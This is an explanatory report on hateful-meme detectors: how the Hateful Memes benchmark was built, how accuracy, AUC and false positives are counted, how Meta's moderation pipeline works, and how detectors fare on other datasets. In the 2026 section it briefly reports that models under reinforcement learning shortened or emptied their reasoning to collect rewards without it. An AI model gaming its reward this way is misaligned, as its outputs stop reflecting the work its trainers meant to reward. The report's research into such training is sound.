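# Detecting hateful memes: benchmark accuracy and the errors that matter in content moderation

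## What does a hateful-meme detector do on a platform, and how are its errors counted?

A hateful-meme detector is a machine-learning system that estimates whether a meme attacks people because of their race, religion, sex or a similar characteristic. A meme here is an image with overlaid text whose meaning depends on the combination of the two. Social media companies use detectors because their users post far more than any staff could look at. Many detectors are multimodal models, which process image and text together. Researchers usually compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of examples with known answers. The best-known benchmark is Hateful Memes, which Facebook AI, a research group at the company now called Meta, released in May 2020.

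Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, illustrate the difficulty with the sentence "love the way you smell today". Alone, the sentence is a compliment and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but together they make an insult. So do "look how many people love you" and a picture of a tumbleweed. Changing either the text or the image removes the insult. Over a picture of roses, the first sentence is a compliment again, and "skunks have a very particular smell" over the skunk is just a remark about skunks. When a minimal edit like this makes a hateful meme harmless, Kiela and colleagues call the result a benign confounder, and they built many of them into the benchmark.

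A late-fusion detector runs one model on the text and another on the image, then averages the two scores. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020) describes this design as easier to build but less effective on complex memes. A little algebra shows one reason. Let the image model score the skunk a and the tumbleweed b, and let the text model score the smell sentence c and the love sentence d. To catch both insults, skunk with smell and tumbleweed with love, the two averages must exceed some cut-off t, so a + c > 2t and b + d > 2t. If the pictures are swapped and both new memes are harmless nonsense, the system should leave them alone, which requires a + d ≤ 2t and b + c ≤ 2t. The first pair of conditions adds up to a + b + c + d > 4t and the second pair to a + b + c + d ≤ 4t, so no set of scores can satisfy both. An early-fusion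 model combines image and text before it classifies, so it can give each pairing its own score and avoid this contradiction.

### What counts as hateful

The skunk meme is mean but not hate speech, because it does not target anyone for belonging to a group. For the benchmark, Kiela and colleagues define hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people based on a protected characteristic. Their list covers race and ethnicity, nationality, immigration status, religion, caste, disability or disease, sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. An attack can be violent or dehumanizing speech (such as comparing people to animals), a statement that a group is inferior, or a call to exclude or segregate it. Mocking a hate crime also counts.

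The definition exempts attacks on individuals, including famous ones, as long as they are not based on a protected characteristic. It also exempts attacks on groups that perpetrate hate, such as terrorist organizations. But a meme that equates a terrorist organization with the people of some ethnicity is still hateful, so a detector needs some knowledge of the world to apply the rule. Kiela and colleagues also decided against a middle category for posts that are offensive but not hateful, because they thought it would blur the boundary. In practice, a platform can also use a two-way label directly to decide what to do with a post.

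In 2020 this definition mirrored Facebook's own rules, which have since changed. Meta now uses the term "hateful conduct" instead of "hate speech", and the deleted passages marked in the change log of its *Hateful Conduct* policy include a ban on comparing women to household objects. That deletion matters for the benchmark because Kiela and colleagues found that its memes frequently use words such as "dishwasher" to demean women. A moderator might still remove such a meme as an insult, but the rules no longer explicitly prohibit the comparison. The benchmark's definition also treats immigration status like race, whereas Meta protects migrants and refugees only from what it considers the most severe attacks.

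The standard varies even within one company. The advertising rules that accompany Meta's *Hateful Conduct* ban slurs in every context, while ordinary posts may contain them in some contexts. Other platforms write their own policies, and national laws on hate speech add further rules. Whether a detector has made an error therefore depends on which rule applies. This report calls a post hateful if it breaks the applicable rule against hate speech, and permitted if it does not.

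Two kinds of permitted speech, satire and counter-speech, closely resemble hate. Satire imitates or exaggerates a view to mock it. For example, a meme mocking prejudice against left-handed people might show a man standing guard over a drawer of scissors, with the caption "First they smudge the ink, then they take the country". Counter-speech answers, condemns or mocks hate, often by repeating or showing it. An example could be a screenshot of a post that reads "No left-handers in our town!", under the words "My neighbor wrote this. Left-handers are welcome at my table." This meme includes the full hostile sentence but opposes it. Meta permits satire only if it mocks or criticizes the offending elements, or attributes them to someone else for that purpose. It lets people share hateful speech to condemn or report on it if their intention is clear, and reserves the right to remove the post if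 it is not.

### The path of a post

Suppose a user uploads a meme that repeats a hateful caption to condemn it. We can trace most of such a post's path through moderation using Meta's descriptions of its own systems, which date from different years.

Software first compares the upload with content that Meta has already found to break its rules. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), the technology is very good at recognizing the same item again and acts on exact or very close matches. It has trouble with small differences. Meta's example is a misleading image about public health that becomes accurate when someone changes two words. Adding a few words of condemnation to a known hateful meme is a similar change.

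If there is no match, a model predicts whether the post is hate speech and outputs a score, here between 0 and 1. A separate enforcement system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people, sends it to human reviewers or leaves it alone. The action usually depends on one or more thresholds, which are scores above which the system acts. In a hypothetical example, a platform might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a reviewer, show those between 0.5 and 0.7 to fewer people, and ignore the rest.

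Reduced distribution means the post stays up but fewer users see it in their feeds. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, the strength of the reduction can depend on the system's confidence and the user's earlier violations. Meta also shows less "borderline" hate speech, which nearly breaks its rules, to users who prefer not to see it.

Posts that go to human review join a queue. In 2024 Meta ordered the queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it was spreading, and how likely it was to break the rules. Reviewers can consider context that the software may have missed. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a historical slur, which one person may use as an attack and another as self-empowerment. The reviewers' decisions then become training data for the models.

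Suppose the reviewer overlooks the condemnation and removes the meme. The user is notified and can accept the decision or ask for another review. Under the procedure in Meta's *Appealed content*, the meme stays hidden during that review. If the second reviewer agrees with the removal, the meme stays off the platform; if not, a third reviewer decides. When an appeal succeeds, Meta restores the post by putting it back or removing a warning cover. Meta can also restore posts that nobody appealed, for example when one successful appeal applies to many copies of the same image. Not every restoration corrects a mistake, since Meta's *Restored content* also mentions posts that come back because a once-malicious link in them has become safe.

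If the detector misses a hateful post, another user has to report it, and software or a person then examines the report. If Meta leaves the post up, the user who reported it can appeal as well. A few cases go on to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board found that a deepfake video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it on Facebook.

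Meta now relies more on user reports. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automatic filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and that for less severe ones Meta would wait for someone to report the post. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, this was a shift away from proactive enforcement against hateful content. A hateful meme may therefore stay up until a user reports it, however good the detector is.

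AI is also taking over more of the reviewing. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, relays a Financial Times report from June 2026 that AI tools did about half of Meta's review tasks and that the company wanted to reach 90 percent by the end of the year. The target applies to specific content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). The tools are large language models (LLMs), the kind of general-purpose system behind chatbots. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the rules, user reports and appeals stay in place, and people still make the most complex and consequential decisions.

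The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists fewer wrongful removals among the possible benefits of using LLMs in content moderation, and trouble with sarcasm, humor and coded language among the known risks. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems miss nuance and often take down posts they should not. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing the rules and found 10 percent more actual violations. The two figures reflect the two ways a detector can fail, by taking down permitted posts and by missing violations.

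### Four outcomes and four rates

A post is either hateful or permitted, and the detector either flags it or lets it through. Flagging a hateful post is a true positive, and flagging a permitted one is a false positive. Letting a hateful post through is a false negative, and letting a permitted one through is a true negative.

In this invented example, a detector gives each of 100 memes a score between 0 and 1. Of these memes, 40 are hateful and 60 are permitted. Each row counts the outcomes at a different threshold.

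| Threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 57 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 54 | 75% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 36 | 4 | 15 | 45 | 90% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 38 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.6, the detector flags 36 memes, of which 30 are hateful and 6 are permitted. Four rates measure its performance.

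Accuracy is the share of all memes that the detector sorts correctly. Out of 100 memes, it sorts 30 hateful and 54 permitted ones correctly, so its accuracy is 84 percent.

Precision is the share of flagged memes that really are hateful: 30/36, or about 83 percent.

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of hateful memes that the detector flags: 30/40, or 75 percent.

The false positive rate is the share of permitted memes that it flags: 6/60, or 10 percent.

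Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the same 6 wrongly flagged memes. The false positive rate is their share of all permitted memes, while precision falls as their share of all flagged memes rises. Precision therefore depends on the proportion of memes that are hateful, which on a real platform is far below the 40 percent assumed here.

### Moving the threshold

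The platform chooses the threshold, and the detector's errors change with it. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts false positives from 6 to 3 but doubles false negatives from 10 to 20. If the platform lowers it to 0.4 instead, the detector misses only 4 hateful memes but flags 15 permitted ones. Of these three settings, 0.6 is the most accurate; accuracy falls to 77 percent at 0.8 and 81 percent at 0.4. Zuckerberg announced a change to a higher threshold in January 2025, saying that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He called it "a tradeoff" and conceded that Meta would catch less harmful content.

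The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots all these thresholds, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It starts at 0 percent on both axes, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve passes through the points in the table (a false positive rate of 5 percent with recall of 50 percent, then 10 and 75, 25 and 90, and 50 and 95). It ends at 100 percent on both axes, where the detector flags everything. A good detector's curve rises steeply at the left edge because the detector catches most of the hateful memes before it starts to flag many permitted ones. If a detector assigns scores at random, its curve is close to the diagonal.

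AUC is the area under this curve, and it equals the chance that a random hateful meme scores higher than a random permitted one. The 100 memes form 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one hateful and one permitted meme. The rows of the table divide the scores into five bands. The hateful meme is in the higher band in 2,010 pairs, and both memes are in the same band in another 234, which by convention count as half each. The AUC is then (2,010 + 117) / 2,400, or about 0.89. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives the same number. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a detector that ranked every hateful meme above every permitted one would reach 1.

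AUC covers every threshold, so researchers can use it to compare two detectors without first agreeing on the score at which a platform should act. Kiela and colleagues recommend it as the main measure for Hateful Memes. They also ask for accuracy, which is easier to interpret, and consider it suitable because half of their test memes are hateful.

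## How was the Hateful Memes benchmark built, and what does a score on it measure?

Kiela and colleagues built Hateful Memes from real social media posts. They filtered out most of the posts, rebuilt the rest on new photographs, and edited many of the hateful ones to make them harmless. They also composed the test set so that half of its memes are hateful. A score measures how well a detector sorts this particular collection, so its meaning depends on which memes they included.

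### From a million posts to 10,000 memes

Kiela and colleagues started with more than 1 million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. Discarding duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. They hired annotators from an outside company, trained them for four hours in the benchmark's definition of hate speech, and gave them feedback in three practice rounds. The annotators removed memes that were not in English, as well as those containing slurs, nudity or sexual content, self-harm, child exploitation, calls to violence, or invitations to terrorism or human trafficking. About 46,000 candidates remained.

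For each candidate, an annotator searched the stock-photo agency Getty Images for a picture that could replace the original without changing the meme's meaning or intent. The annotator then placed the original text over the new picture, or dropped the meme if no suitable picture existed. The team replaced the pictures mainly for legal reasons. Nobody knew who had made the original memes, whereas the license from Getty allows researchers to share its pictures. Rebuilding the memes also removed some accidental clues, such as the look of a particular meme-making tool, that a detector might have learned to associate with hate.

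Other annotators then rated the rebuilt memes as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful, or unsure. If they disagreed strongly, an expert decided, and if the experts also disagreed, the team discarded the meme. For the hateful memes, annotators tried to make benign confounders by changing the image or the text. The finished dataset has exactly 10,000 memes, including the confounders. Annotators spent an average of 27 minutes per finished meme, or about 4,500 hours in total. The team used 8,500 memes for training, 500 for development (comparing settings before the final test), and 1,000 for testing.

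### What the filters removed

Kiela and colleagues removed memes containing slurs on the grounds that a slur is hateful whatever the picture shows, so it does not test whether a detector can combine text and image. This excluded many easy cases of hate and probably some difficult permitted memes, such as those in which people use a slur for their own group. A platform has to deal with both kinds, but a benchmark score does not measure how well a detector handles either.

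The benchmark's definition of hate speech includes violent speech, but annotators removed calls to violence before anyone rated the memes for hate. A meme urging people to burn down a mosque would therefore be missing from the benchmark, although a platform would want to catch it more than almost anything else. The language filter and the American source groups narrow the test further, so a detector with an excellent score might fail completely on memes in Burmese or on insults that only make sense in Myanmar.

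The search for replacement pictures probably favored memes with generic scenes. A photo agency has plenty of photos of skunks and smiling families, but it is less likely to have cartoon frogs, film stills or screenshots of other people's posts. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that published the benchmark, asked whether the authors had checked for this kind of bias.

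Discarding the memes on which experts disagreed made the labels more reliable, but a platform still has to decide what to do with posts that its reviewers disagree about. People and detectors would both probably score lower if the benchmark had kept the disputed memes. Because of deduplication, each meme also counts only once in the benchmark, while a single viral meme can account for thousands of posts in a feed.

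According to Facebook AI's *The Hateful Memes Challenge README*, each record consists of an image, its text and, where provided, a label. The records include no captions, comment threads or information about the person or group that posted the meme. If a user shares a hateful meme with the comment "my son's classmates are passing this around, please talk to your kids", the condemnation is in the comment, which a detector trained on these records does not take as input. The benchmark also supplies the meme's text in typed form, whereas a platform must first extract it from the image. *Memes in the Wild* (2021) found that extraction errors make multimodal models perform worse.

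### Benign confounders and the test mix

The test set combines five kinds of memes in fixed proportions.

| Kind of meme | Share | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal hate: hateful only through the combination | 40% | Hateful |
| Unimodal hate: the text or image is hateful by itself | 10% | Hateful |
| Image confounder: same text as a hateful meme, new image | 20% | Not hateful |
| Text confounder: same image as a hateful meme, new text | 20% | Not hateful |
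| Random harmless meme | 10% | Not hateful |

Suppose the test set also includes the hateful original of each confounder. Of every 100 memes, 20 are image confounders, and each shares its text with a hateful meme. A detector that uses only the text must label both memes the same way, so it gets one wrong. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 80 percent. A detector that uses only the image has the same limit because of the 20 text confounders. Actual models did much worse. In the revised version of their paper, Kiela and colleagues report 62.8 percent for a text-only model and less than 53 percent for image-only models, when guessing would give 50.

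Confounders also make individual words less useful as clues. Words such as "black", "white" and "dishwasher" are frequent in the image confounders too, so a detector that flagged every meme containing "dishwasher" would make many mistakes.

Trying to build confounders also let annotators identify unimodal hate. If no new text can make a meme harmless, the image must be hateful by itself. If no new image can, the text is probably hateful by itself, although the annotator may have failed to find a suitable image. Almost all of the unimodal hate was in the text. Unimodal hateful memes tend to use stronger language than the other memes and often target religious groups.

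This mix suits a test of multimodal reasoning, but it does not resemble what people post. Hateful memes are far more common in it than on a platform. Of every 100 memes, 50 are permitted, and 40 of those are edited versions of hateful memes, while only 10 are ordinary. The benchmark's false positive rate therefore mostly measures how often a detector flags the edited versions.

Suppose a detector flags 30 percent of the confounders and 5 percent of the ordinary memes. Of every 100 test memes, 40 are confounders and 10 are ordinary, so the detector wrongly flags 12.5 of these 50 on average, a false positive rate of 25 percent. On a platform where nearly all permitted posts are ordinary, the rate would be close to 5 percent, so the benchmark can make a detector look worse than it is. It can also make a detector look better than it is, because satire and counter-speech often keep the hostile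 words and image that a confounder changes.

Kiela and colleagues built Hateful Memes as a challenge set for adapting and testing large models already trained on other data, not as an imitation of a social media feed. They warn that their sample is not necessarily representative. They were concerned that models had done remarkably well on earlier tests of image understanding by exploiting patterns in the text. The competition report by Kiela and colleagues gives its aim as further research into multimodal reasoning and understanding, though they also hoped for practical benefits. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and data set*, which announced the benchmark and a $100,000 prize pool, says that AI needs a holistic understanding of memes to become a more effective tool against hate speech. A detector that cannot combine image and text will probably miss some hateful memes on a platform.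 A good score shows that a detector has some of this ability, but it does not measure how many mistakes the detector would make on a platform.

### How reliable are the labels?

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the share of memes on which two raters agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kiela and colleagues report a kappa of 68.4 percent for the hatefulness ratings and describe it as moderate. As a rough illustration, two raters who each call half of the memes hateful would agree on half of them by chance, so a kappa of 0.684 would mean that they agreed on about 84 percent.

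The final labels should be better than that, since most come from a majority vote and experts settled the difficult cases. An expert also rechecked the full development and test sets.

Participants in the competition still found mistakes. In *Question on Specific Image Classification*, a thread on the forum of DrivenData, which hosted the competition, one participant listed 78 memes that deserved another look. The organizers checked the memes flagged in the thread and confirmed that some were mislabeled. They left the training data unchanged because the competition had already started. Facebook AI also acknowledges in its README that some training labels are wrong, but expects errors in the development set and the original test set to be very rare.

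Neither source estimates how many labels are wrong. Errors in the training data make it harder for a model to learn which memes are hateful, while errors in the test set limit the score it can reach by judging memes correctly. If 3 percent of the test labels were wrong, a detector that judged every meme correctly would have an accuracy of 97 percent, and a detector could score higher only by repeating some of the annotators' mistakes.

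Whether a label is correct depends on the benchmark's definition of hate speech. That definition was close to Facebook's rules at the time, but the organizers stressed in the forum thread that it was not the company's official policy and that the annotators did not work for Facebook. They wanted researchers to be able to study the technical problem without first settling the policy questions.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

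The benchmark has two test sets, and papers do not always make clear which one they use. The original set, called "seen", has 1,000 memes, half of them hateful. For the competition, Facebook AI added an "unseen" set of 2,000 memes, of which 750 are hateful. A program that labels everything "not hateful" is therefore 50 percent accurate on the seen set and 62.5 percent accurate on the unseen one.

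Accuracy can be misleading. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) report that the image-only model ResNet-101 had an accuracy of 63 percent on the unseen set, hardly better than labeling everything "not hateful". Macro-F1 shows the problem more clearly. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 that is high only if both are high, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for hateful memes and the F1 for permitted ones. ResNet-101 had a macro-F1 of 0.38, about what a program would get by never flagging anything.

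The table below gives accuracy and AUC in percent. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and the competition figures come from DrivenData's results page, *Hateful Memes*.

| System | Year | Test set | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual BERT COCO, first version of the paper | 2020 | 1,000 memes, half hateful | 64.7 | 71.4 |
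| Visual BERT COCO, revised version | – | 1,000 memes, half hateful | 69.5 | 75.4 |
| Top five competition entries | 2020 | Unseen | 70–75 | 79–84 |
| RGCL | 2024 | Seen | 78.8 | 87.0 |
| VPD | 2024 | Seen | 80.8 | 89.2 |
| LMM-RGCL | 2025 | Seen | 82.1 | 91.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (Kmainasi and colleagues) | 2026 | Unseen | 82.0 | – |
| Trained annotators | 2020 | 1,000 memes, half hateful | 84.7 | – |

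Visual BERT COCO, an early-fusion model pretrained on captioned photographs, performed best of the models Kiela and colleagues tested. Its reported accuracy differs by almost 5 points between the two versions of their paper, so the apparent progress since 2020 depends on which version a later author cites.

More than 3,000 people entered the competition. The winner reached an AUC of 0.8450, according to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners*. DrivenData contrasts the top five entries' accuracy of 70 to 75 percent with the earlier baseline of under 65 percent. Much of that difference could come from the change of test set, because a model that never flags anything scores 12.5 points higher on the unseen memes than on the earlier test set. AUC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the proportion of hateful memes. The winner's AUC was 13 points higher than the first baseline's.

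#### Retrieval-guided contrastive training

LMM-RGCL starts from a large multimodal model, which can process images and generate text. The best version uses Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the first stage of training, the model learns to output "benign" or "hateful" for each meme. At the same time, a small added network turns the model's internal representation of the meme into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a simple classifier learns to predict the label from the embedding.

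In the second stage, the large model stays fixed and only the added parts continue to learn. For each training meme, the program searches the training set for a very similar meme with the same label and a very similar one with the opposite label. It then adjusts the embeddings to move the meme closer to the first and away from the second. These adjustments are meant to reduce −log(eˢ/(eˢ + eᵈ)), where s is the meme's similarity to the first and d is its similarity to the second. With s = 0.8 and d = 0.7, this quantity is about 0.64. If d falls to 0, it drops to about 0.37.

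The method seems well suited to benign confounders. A hateful meme and its confounder share an image or a text, so their embeddings are likely to start out close together even though their labels differ. Mei and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of the same model gives an accuracy of 78.6 percent, the first stage alone gives 81.4, and both stages together give 82.1. The second, contrastive stage adds only 0.7 points, though it helps more with memes from other datasets.

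Some of the remaining errors are visual. In one hateful meme, the model failed to recognize that a swimmer had a disability. Other memes require several steps of reasoning about what the image and text imply together.

#### Explaining before deciding

A moderator who receives only a "hateful" label still has to work out who the target is and which rule the meme breaks. In an explain-then-detect system, the model generates an explanation before it classifies the meme. Earlier attempts at this often reduced accuracy. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, attribute this to explanations that often missed the actual target or type of attack, and to training that rewarded the right yes-or-no answer but taught the model too little about how to reason.

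ExPO-HM is modeled on the training of human moderators. The model first studies a policy manual that describes the kinds of attack and the protected groups, and learns to assign memes to these categories. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes several explanations with verdicts for each meme, a program scores them, and training makes those that score above average more likely. For the first half of this stage, the model only has to identify targets and types of attack. After that, in half of the exercises it has to decide whether the meme is hateful.

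The score also depends on the probability the model gives its verdict after writing the explanation, on the idea that a good explanation should leave little doubt about the right answer. With the published settings, a correct yes-or-no verdict gets the full bonus if that probability is at least about 98 percent, and no bonus at 80 percent. The model loses points for a wrong verdict that it gave a very high probability.

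On Hateful Memes, ExPO-HM has a macro-F1 of 81.1 percent, compared with 75.0 for ordinary fine-tuning without explanations and 80.2 for RA-HMD, an earlier detector that combines two-stage training with retrieval. The gain over RA-HMD is small, but ExPO-HM also gives reasons for its verdicts. Human judges found that the reasons supported the verdict in every case they examined, but rated their usefulness only 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.6 for a model trained with standard reinforcement learning.

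#### The 2026 result and general-purpose models

In June 2026, Kmainasi and colleagues also combined explanations with reinforcement learning. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write step-by-step reasoning for the training memes and taught a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model reached 79.2 percent accuracy on the unseen set, and reinforcement learning raised this to 81.2 percent. During reinforcement learning, models tended to shorten their reasoning or leave it empty, since they could get high rewards without it. With an extra reward for sufficiently long reasoning, accuracy reached 82.0 percent.

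This accuracy is about the same as LMM-RGCL's, but the test sets differ. The 2026 model flagged 72.9 percent of the hateful memes and left 87.5 percent of the permitted ones alone. If half of the memes had been hateful, the same rates would have given an accuracy of 80.2 percent. Comparing that figure with LMM-RGCL's is still rough, because the memes are different and may not be equally hard to classify.

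All of these detectors were trained on memes from the benchmark. General-purpose models without such training did worse. Mei and colleagues found an accuracy of 65.0 percent for GPT-4o on the seen set. Kmainasi and colleagues found 71.3 percent for GPT-4.1 on the unseen set, or 74.1 percent when they asked it to reason step by step. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these scores do not show what a general-purpose model could do now. The ExPO-HM paper left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company's server blocked more than 30 percent of the requests for containing harmful content.

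### Comparing detectors with people

To measure human accuracy, Kiela and colleagues asked new annotators, who were trained but not experts, to label the test memes. The annotators agreed with the official labels 84.7 percent of the time. Separate annotators labeled each of ten batches, and accuracy was between 83 and 87 percent in every batch.

The best published score in the table is 2.6 points lower, or 26 memes in 1,000. That is close to the margin of error, because with 1,000 test memes and an accuracy of around 82 percent, chance in which memes were selected can easily shift the result by 2.4 points in either direction. LMM-RGCL leads VPD by 13 memes, or 1.3 points. Mei and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not in the choice of test memes. The NeurIPS reviewer called a test set of this size very limited for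 a benchmark that would steer the work of a whole field.

A future detector that scored 88 percent would agree with the labels more often than the annotators did, but this would not make it a better judge of hate than people in general. The human score of 84.7 percent describes individual annotators, while the labels come from groups and experts, and groups usually do better than their members. If annotators were each right 84.7 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would be right 94 percent of the time and a majority of five 97 percent. Real annotators make some of the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller, but people can clearly do better than 84.7 percent.

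A detector also has more opportunity to learn patterns specific to the benchmark. It trains on 8,500 labeled examples, from which it can learn how these annotators treated borderline jokes or which stock photographs tend to appear in confounders. Learning these patterns raises its score but may not help it classify other memes.

Comparing detectors with people by AUC is even less informative. The first version of the paper reports an AUC of 82.65 percent for the annotators. The winner of the competition passed that in 2020, although none of the top five entries had an accuracy above 75 percent. One likely explanation is that people do not give finely graded scores. Someone who only answers yes or no produces a single point on the ROC curve. The area under the straight lines through that point is the average of the person's recall and the share of permitted memes they leave alone. A detector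 can gain more area by ranking the memes more finely. The revised paper no longer lists a human AUC.

A score near the human figure also does not show which mistakes remain. Kmainasi and colleagues gave their model a further round of training on unlabeled memes, in which it learned from its own majority answer for each meme. Accuracy on the unseen set barely changed, from 82.0 to 81.8 percent. The rates they report imply that the original model missed about 203 of the 750 hateful memes and wrongly flagged about 156 of the 1,250 permitted ones. After the extra training, it missed about 267 and wrongly flagged about 98. Despite the nearly equal accuracy, a platform that mainly wants to avoid removing permitted posts might prefer the later version, while one that mainly wants to catch hate would prefer the original.

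## What do detectors miss when the memes come from outside the benchmark?

The detectors with the best scores on Hateful Memes were trained on thousands of other memes that the same team built in the same way. On a platform, a detector also has to judge memes about new events, in other formats and under other rules. Researchers can estimate how much these differences matter by training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another.

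### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Mei and colleagues did this with six datasets. One of them, HarMeme, contains about 3,000 memes on the politics of COVID-19. The table shows AUC in percent. RGCL is the 2024 predecessor of LMM-RGCL, and Qwen2-VL-7B is the general-purpose model inside LMM-RGCL.

| System | Hateful Memes, after training on it | Hateful Memes, after training on HarMeme | HarMeme, after training on it | HarMeme, after training on Hateful Memes |
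|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGCL | 87.0 | 69.9 | 91.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3 | 71.1 | 91.8 | 63.0 |
| LMM-RGCL, trained classifier | 91.1 | 59.5 | 93.2 | 57.9 |
| LMM-RGCL, vote of similar memes | 90.8 | 77.1 | 93.2 | 88.8 |

When RGCL was trained on HarMeme instead of Hateful Memes, its AUC on Hateful Memes was 17 points lower. When it was trained on Hateful Memes instead of HarMeme, its AUC on HarMeme was more than 27 points lower, and its accuracy there was 61.1 percent. Labeling every meme harmless would have been 65 percent accurate, since 230 of the 354 test memes are harmless.

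What the models learned from Hateful Memes helped very little on HarMeme. Qwen2-VL-7B's AUC on HarMeme was 64.8 percent before any fine-tuning and 63.0 percent after fine-tuning on Hateful Memes. The classifier that gave LMM-RGCL its 82.1 percent accuracy on Hateful Memes had an AUC of only 57.9 percent on HarMeme.

New events probably explain part of the loss. A bowl of soup is harmless in most memes, but in 2020 people used pictures of bat soup to blame Chinese people for the pandemic. A model trained on older memes would not have learned to associate soup with hate.

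The definition of a hateful meme also changes. HarMeme's labels are "very harmful", "partially harmful" and "harmless", and Mei and colleagues counted the first two as hateful. A meme that attacks a politician over the pandemic might be harmful without attacking a protected group. Some apparent misses may therefore be memes that are not hateful under the Hateful Memes definition. Platforms face a similar problem whenever they revise their rules, because the old training labels no longer fully match the new rules.

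### Looking up similar memes

The last row of the table shows the same model as the row above it, but with a different method of classifying memes. For each new meme, a program finds the 20 most similar memes in a labeled collection. It adds the similarity of each hateful neighbor to a total and subtracts the similarity of each benign one. With only three neighbors, two hateful ones with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a benign one with 0.6, the total would be 1.1. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the total, turns this into a score of 0.75.

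The labeled collection can come from a new domain even if the model has never trained on that domain. When Mei and colleagues tested on HarMeme, they took the neighbors from its training memes. Without the neighbors' vote, the best way of getting a verdict from the model gave an AUC of 64.5 percent. The vote raised this to 88.8 percent, closing about 85 percent of the gap to a model trained on HarMeme. The labeled examples account for much of this performance, since the original Qwen2-VL-7B, with no training on hateful memes, reached 80.1 percent with the same kind of vote. Putting four labeled examples into the prompt helped much less, and adding more did not reliably improve the results.

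On Hateful Memes, the vote recovered only about a third of the gap. The benign confounders are a likely reason, because they may be among a hateful meme's closest neighbors.

A platform could use this method to respond to a new trend without retraining its model, by having moderators label some of the new memes and add them to the collection. But HarMeme's training set has 3,013 labeled memes on the same subject as the test memes, so the experiment resembles moderation some way into the pandemic. On the first day of a new event, the collection would have no labeled memes about it.

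### Accuracy that hides missed memes

Mei and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on these datasets without training it on any of them. On Harm-P, a set of memes about US politics, its accuracy was 52.4 percent and its F1 was 5.6 percent. The accuracy is close to that of random guessing, but GPT-4o caught far fewer than the half of harmful memes that random guessing would catch.

We can work out that GPT-4o caught five. The test set has 355 memes, so the model classified 186 correctly and 169 incorrectly. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by that same amount plus the number of errors. Five true positives therefore give 10/(10 + 169), or 5.6 percent. The same calculation works for two other datasets, MultiOFF (offensive memes from several social networks) and PrideMM (memes on LGBTQ+ themes).

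| Dataset | Accuracy | F1 | Harmful memes caught | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-P | 52.4% | 5.6% | 5 of 173 | 1 of 182 |
| MultiOFF | 63.1% | 15.4% | 5 of 58 | 2 of 91 |
| PrideMM | 58.0% | 25.8% | 37 of 247 | 3 of 260 |

For Harm-P and MultiOFF, the paper swaps the numbers of harmful and harmless memes. No set of outcomes could produce the published scores with the numbers as listed, but the scores fit exactly when the numbers are switched back.

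GPT-4o missed 53 of 58 offensive memes on MultiOFF, but a platform that looked only at accuracy would not notice, because the model's accuracy was close to its 65.0 percent on Hateful Memes.

GPT-4o flagged 53 memes across the three datasets and was right about 47 of them, which looks more like a very strict standard for hatefulness than random confusion. That standard might be reasonable for Harm-P and MultiOFF, whose labels cover harmful or offensive memes in general. It is harder to defend on PrideMM, where the labels mark hate speech and the model missed 85 percent of it. A lower threshold might have caught more, but Mei and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the model's probabilities. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

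### Text that the software misreads

A detector can also miss a hateful meme because text-recognition software misreads the words on it. In 2021, *Memes in the Wild* tested models trained on Hateful Memes using the same memes and labels, but replaced the benchmark's typed text with the output of text-recognition software. The F1 of a text-only model fell from 0.41 to 0.32, and that of a late-fusion model fell from 0.50 to 0.47.

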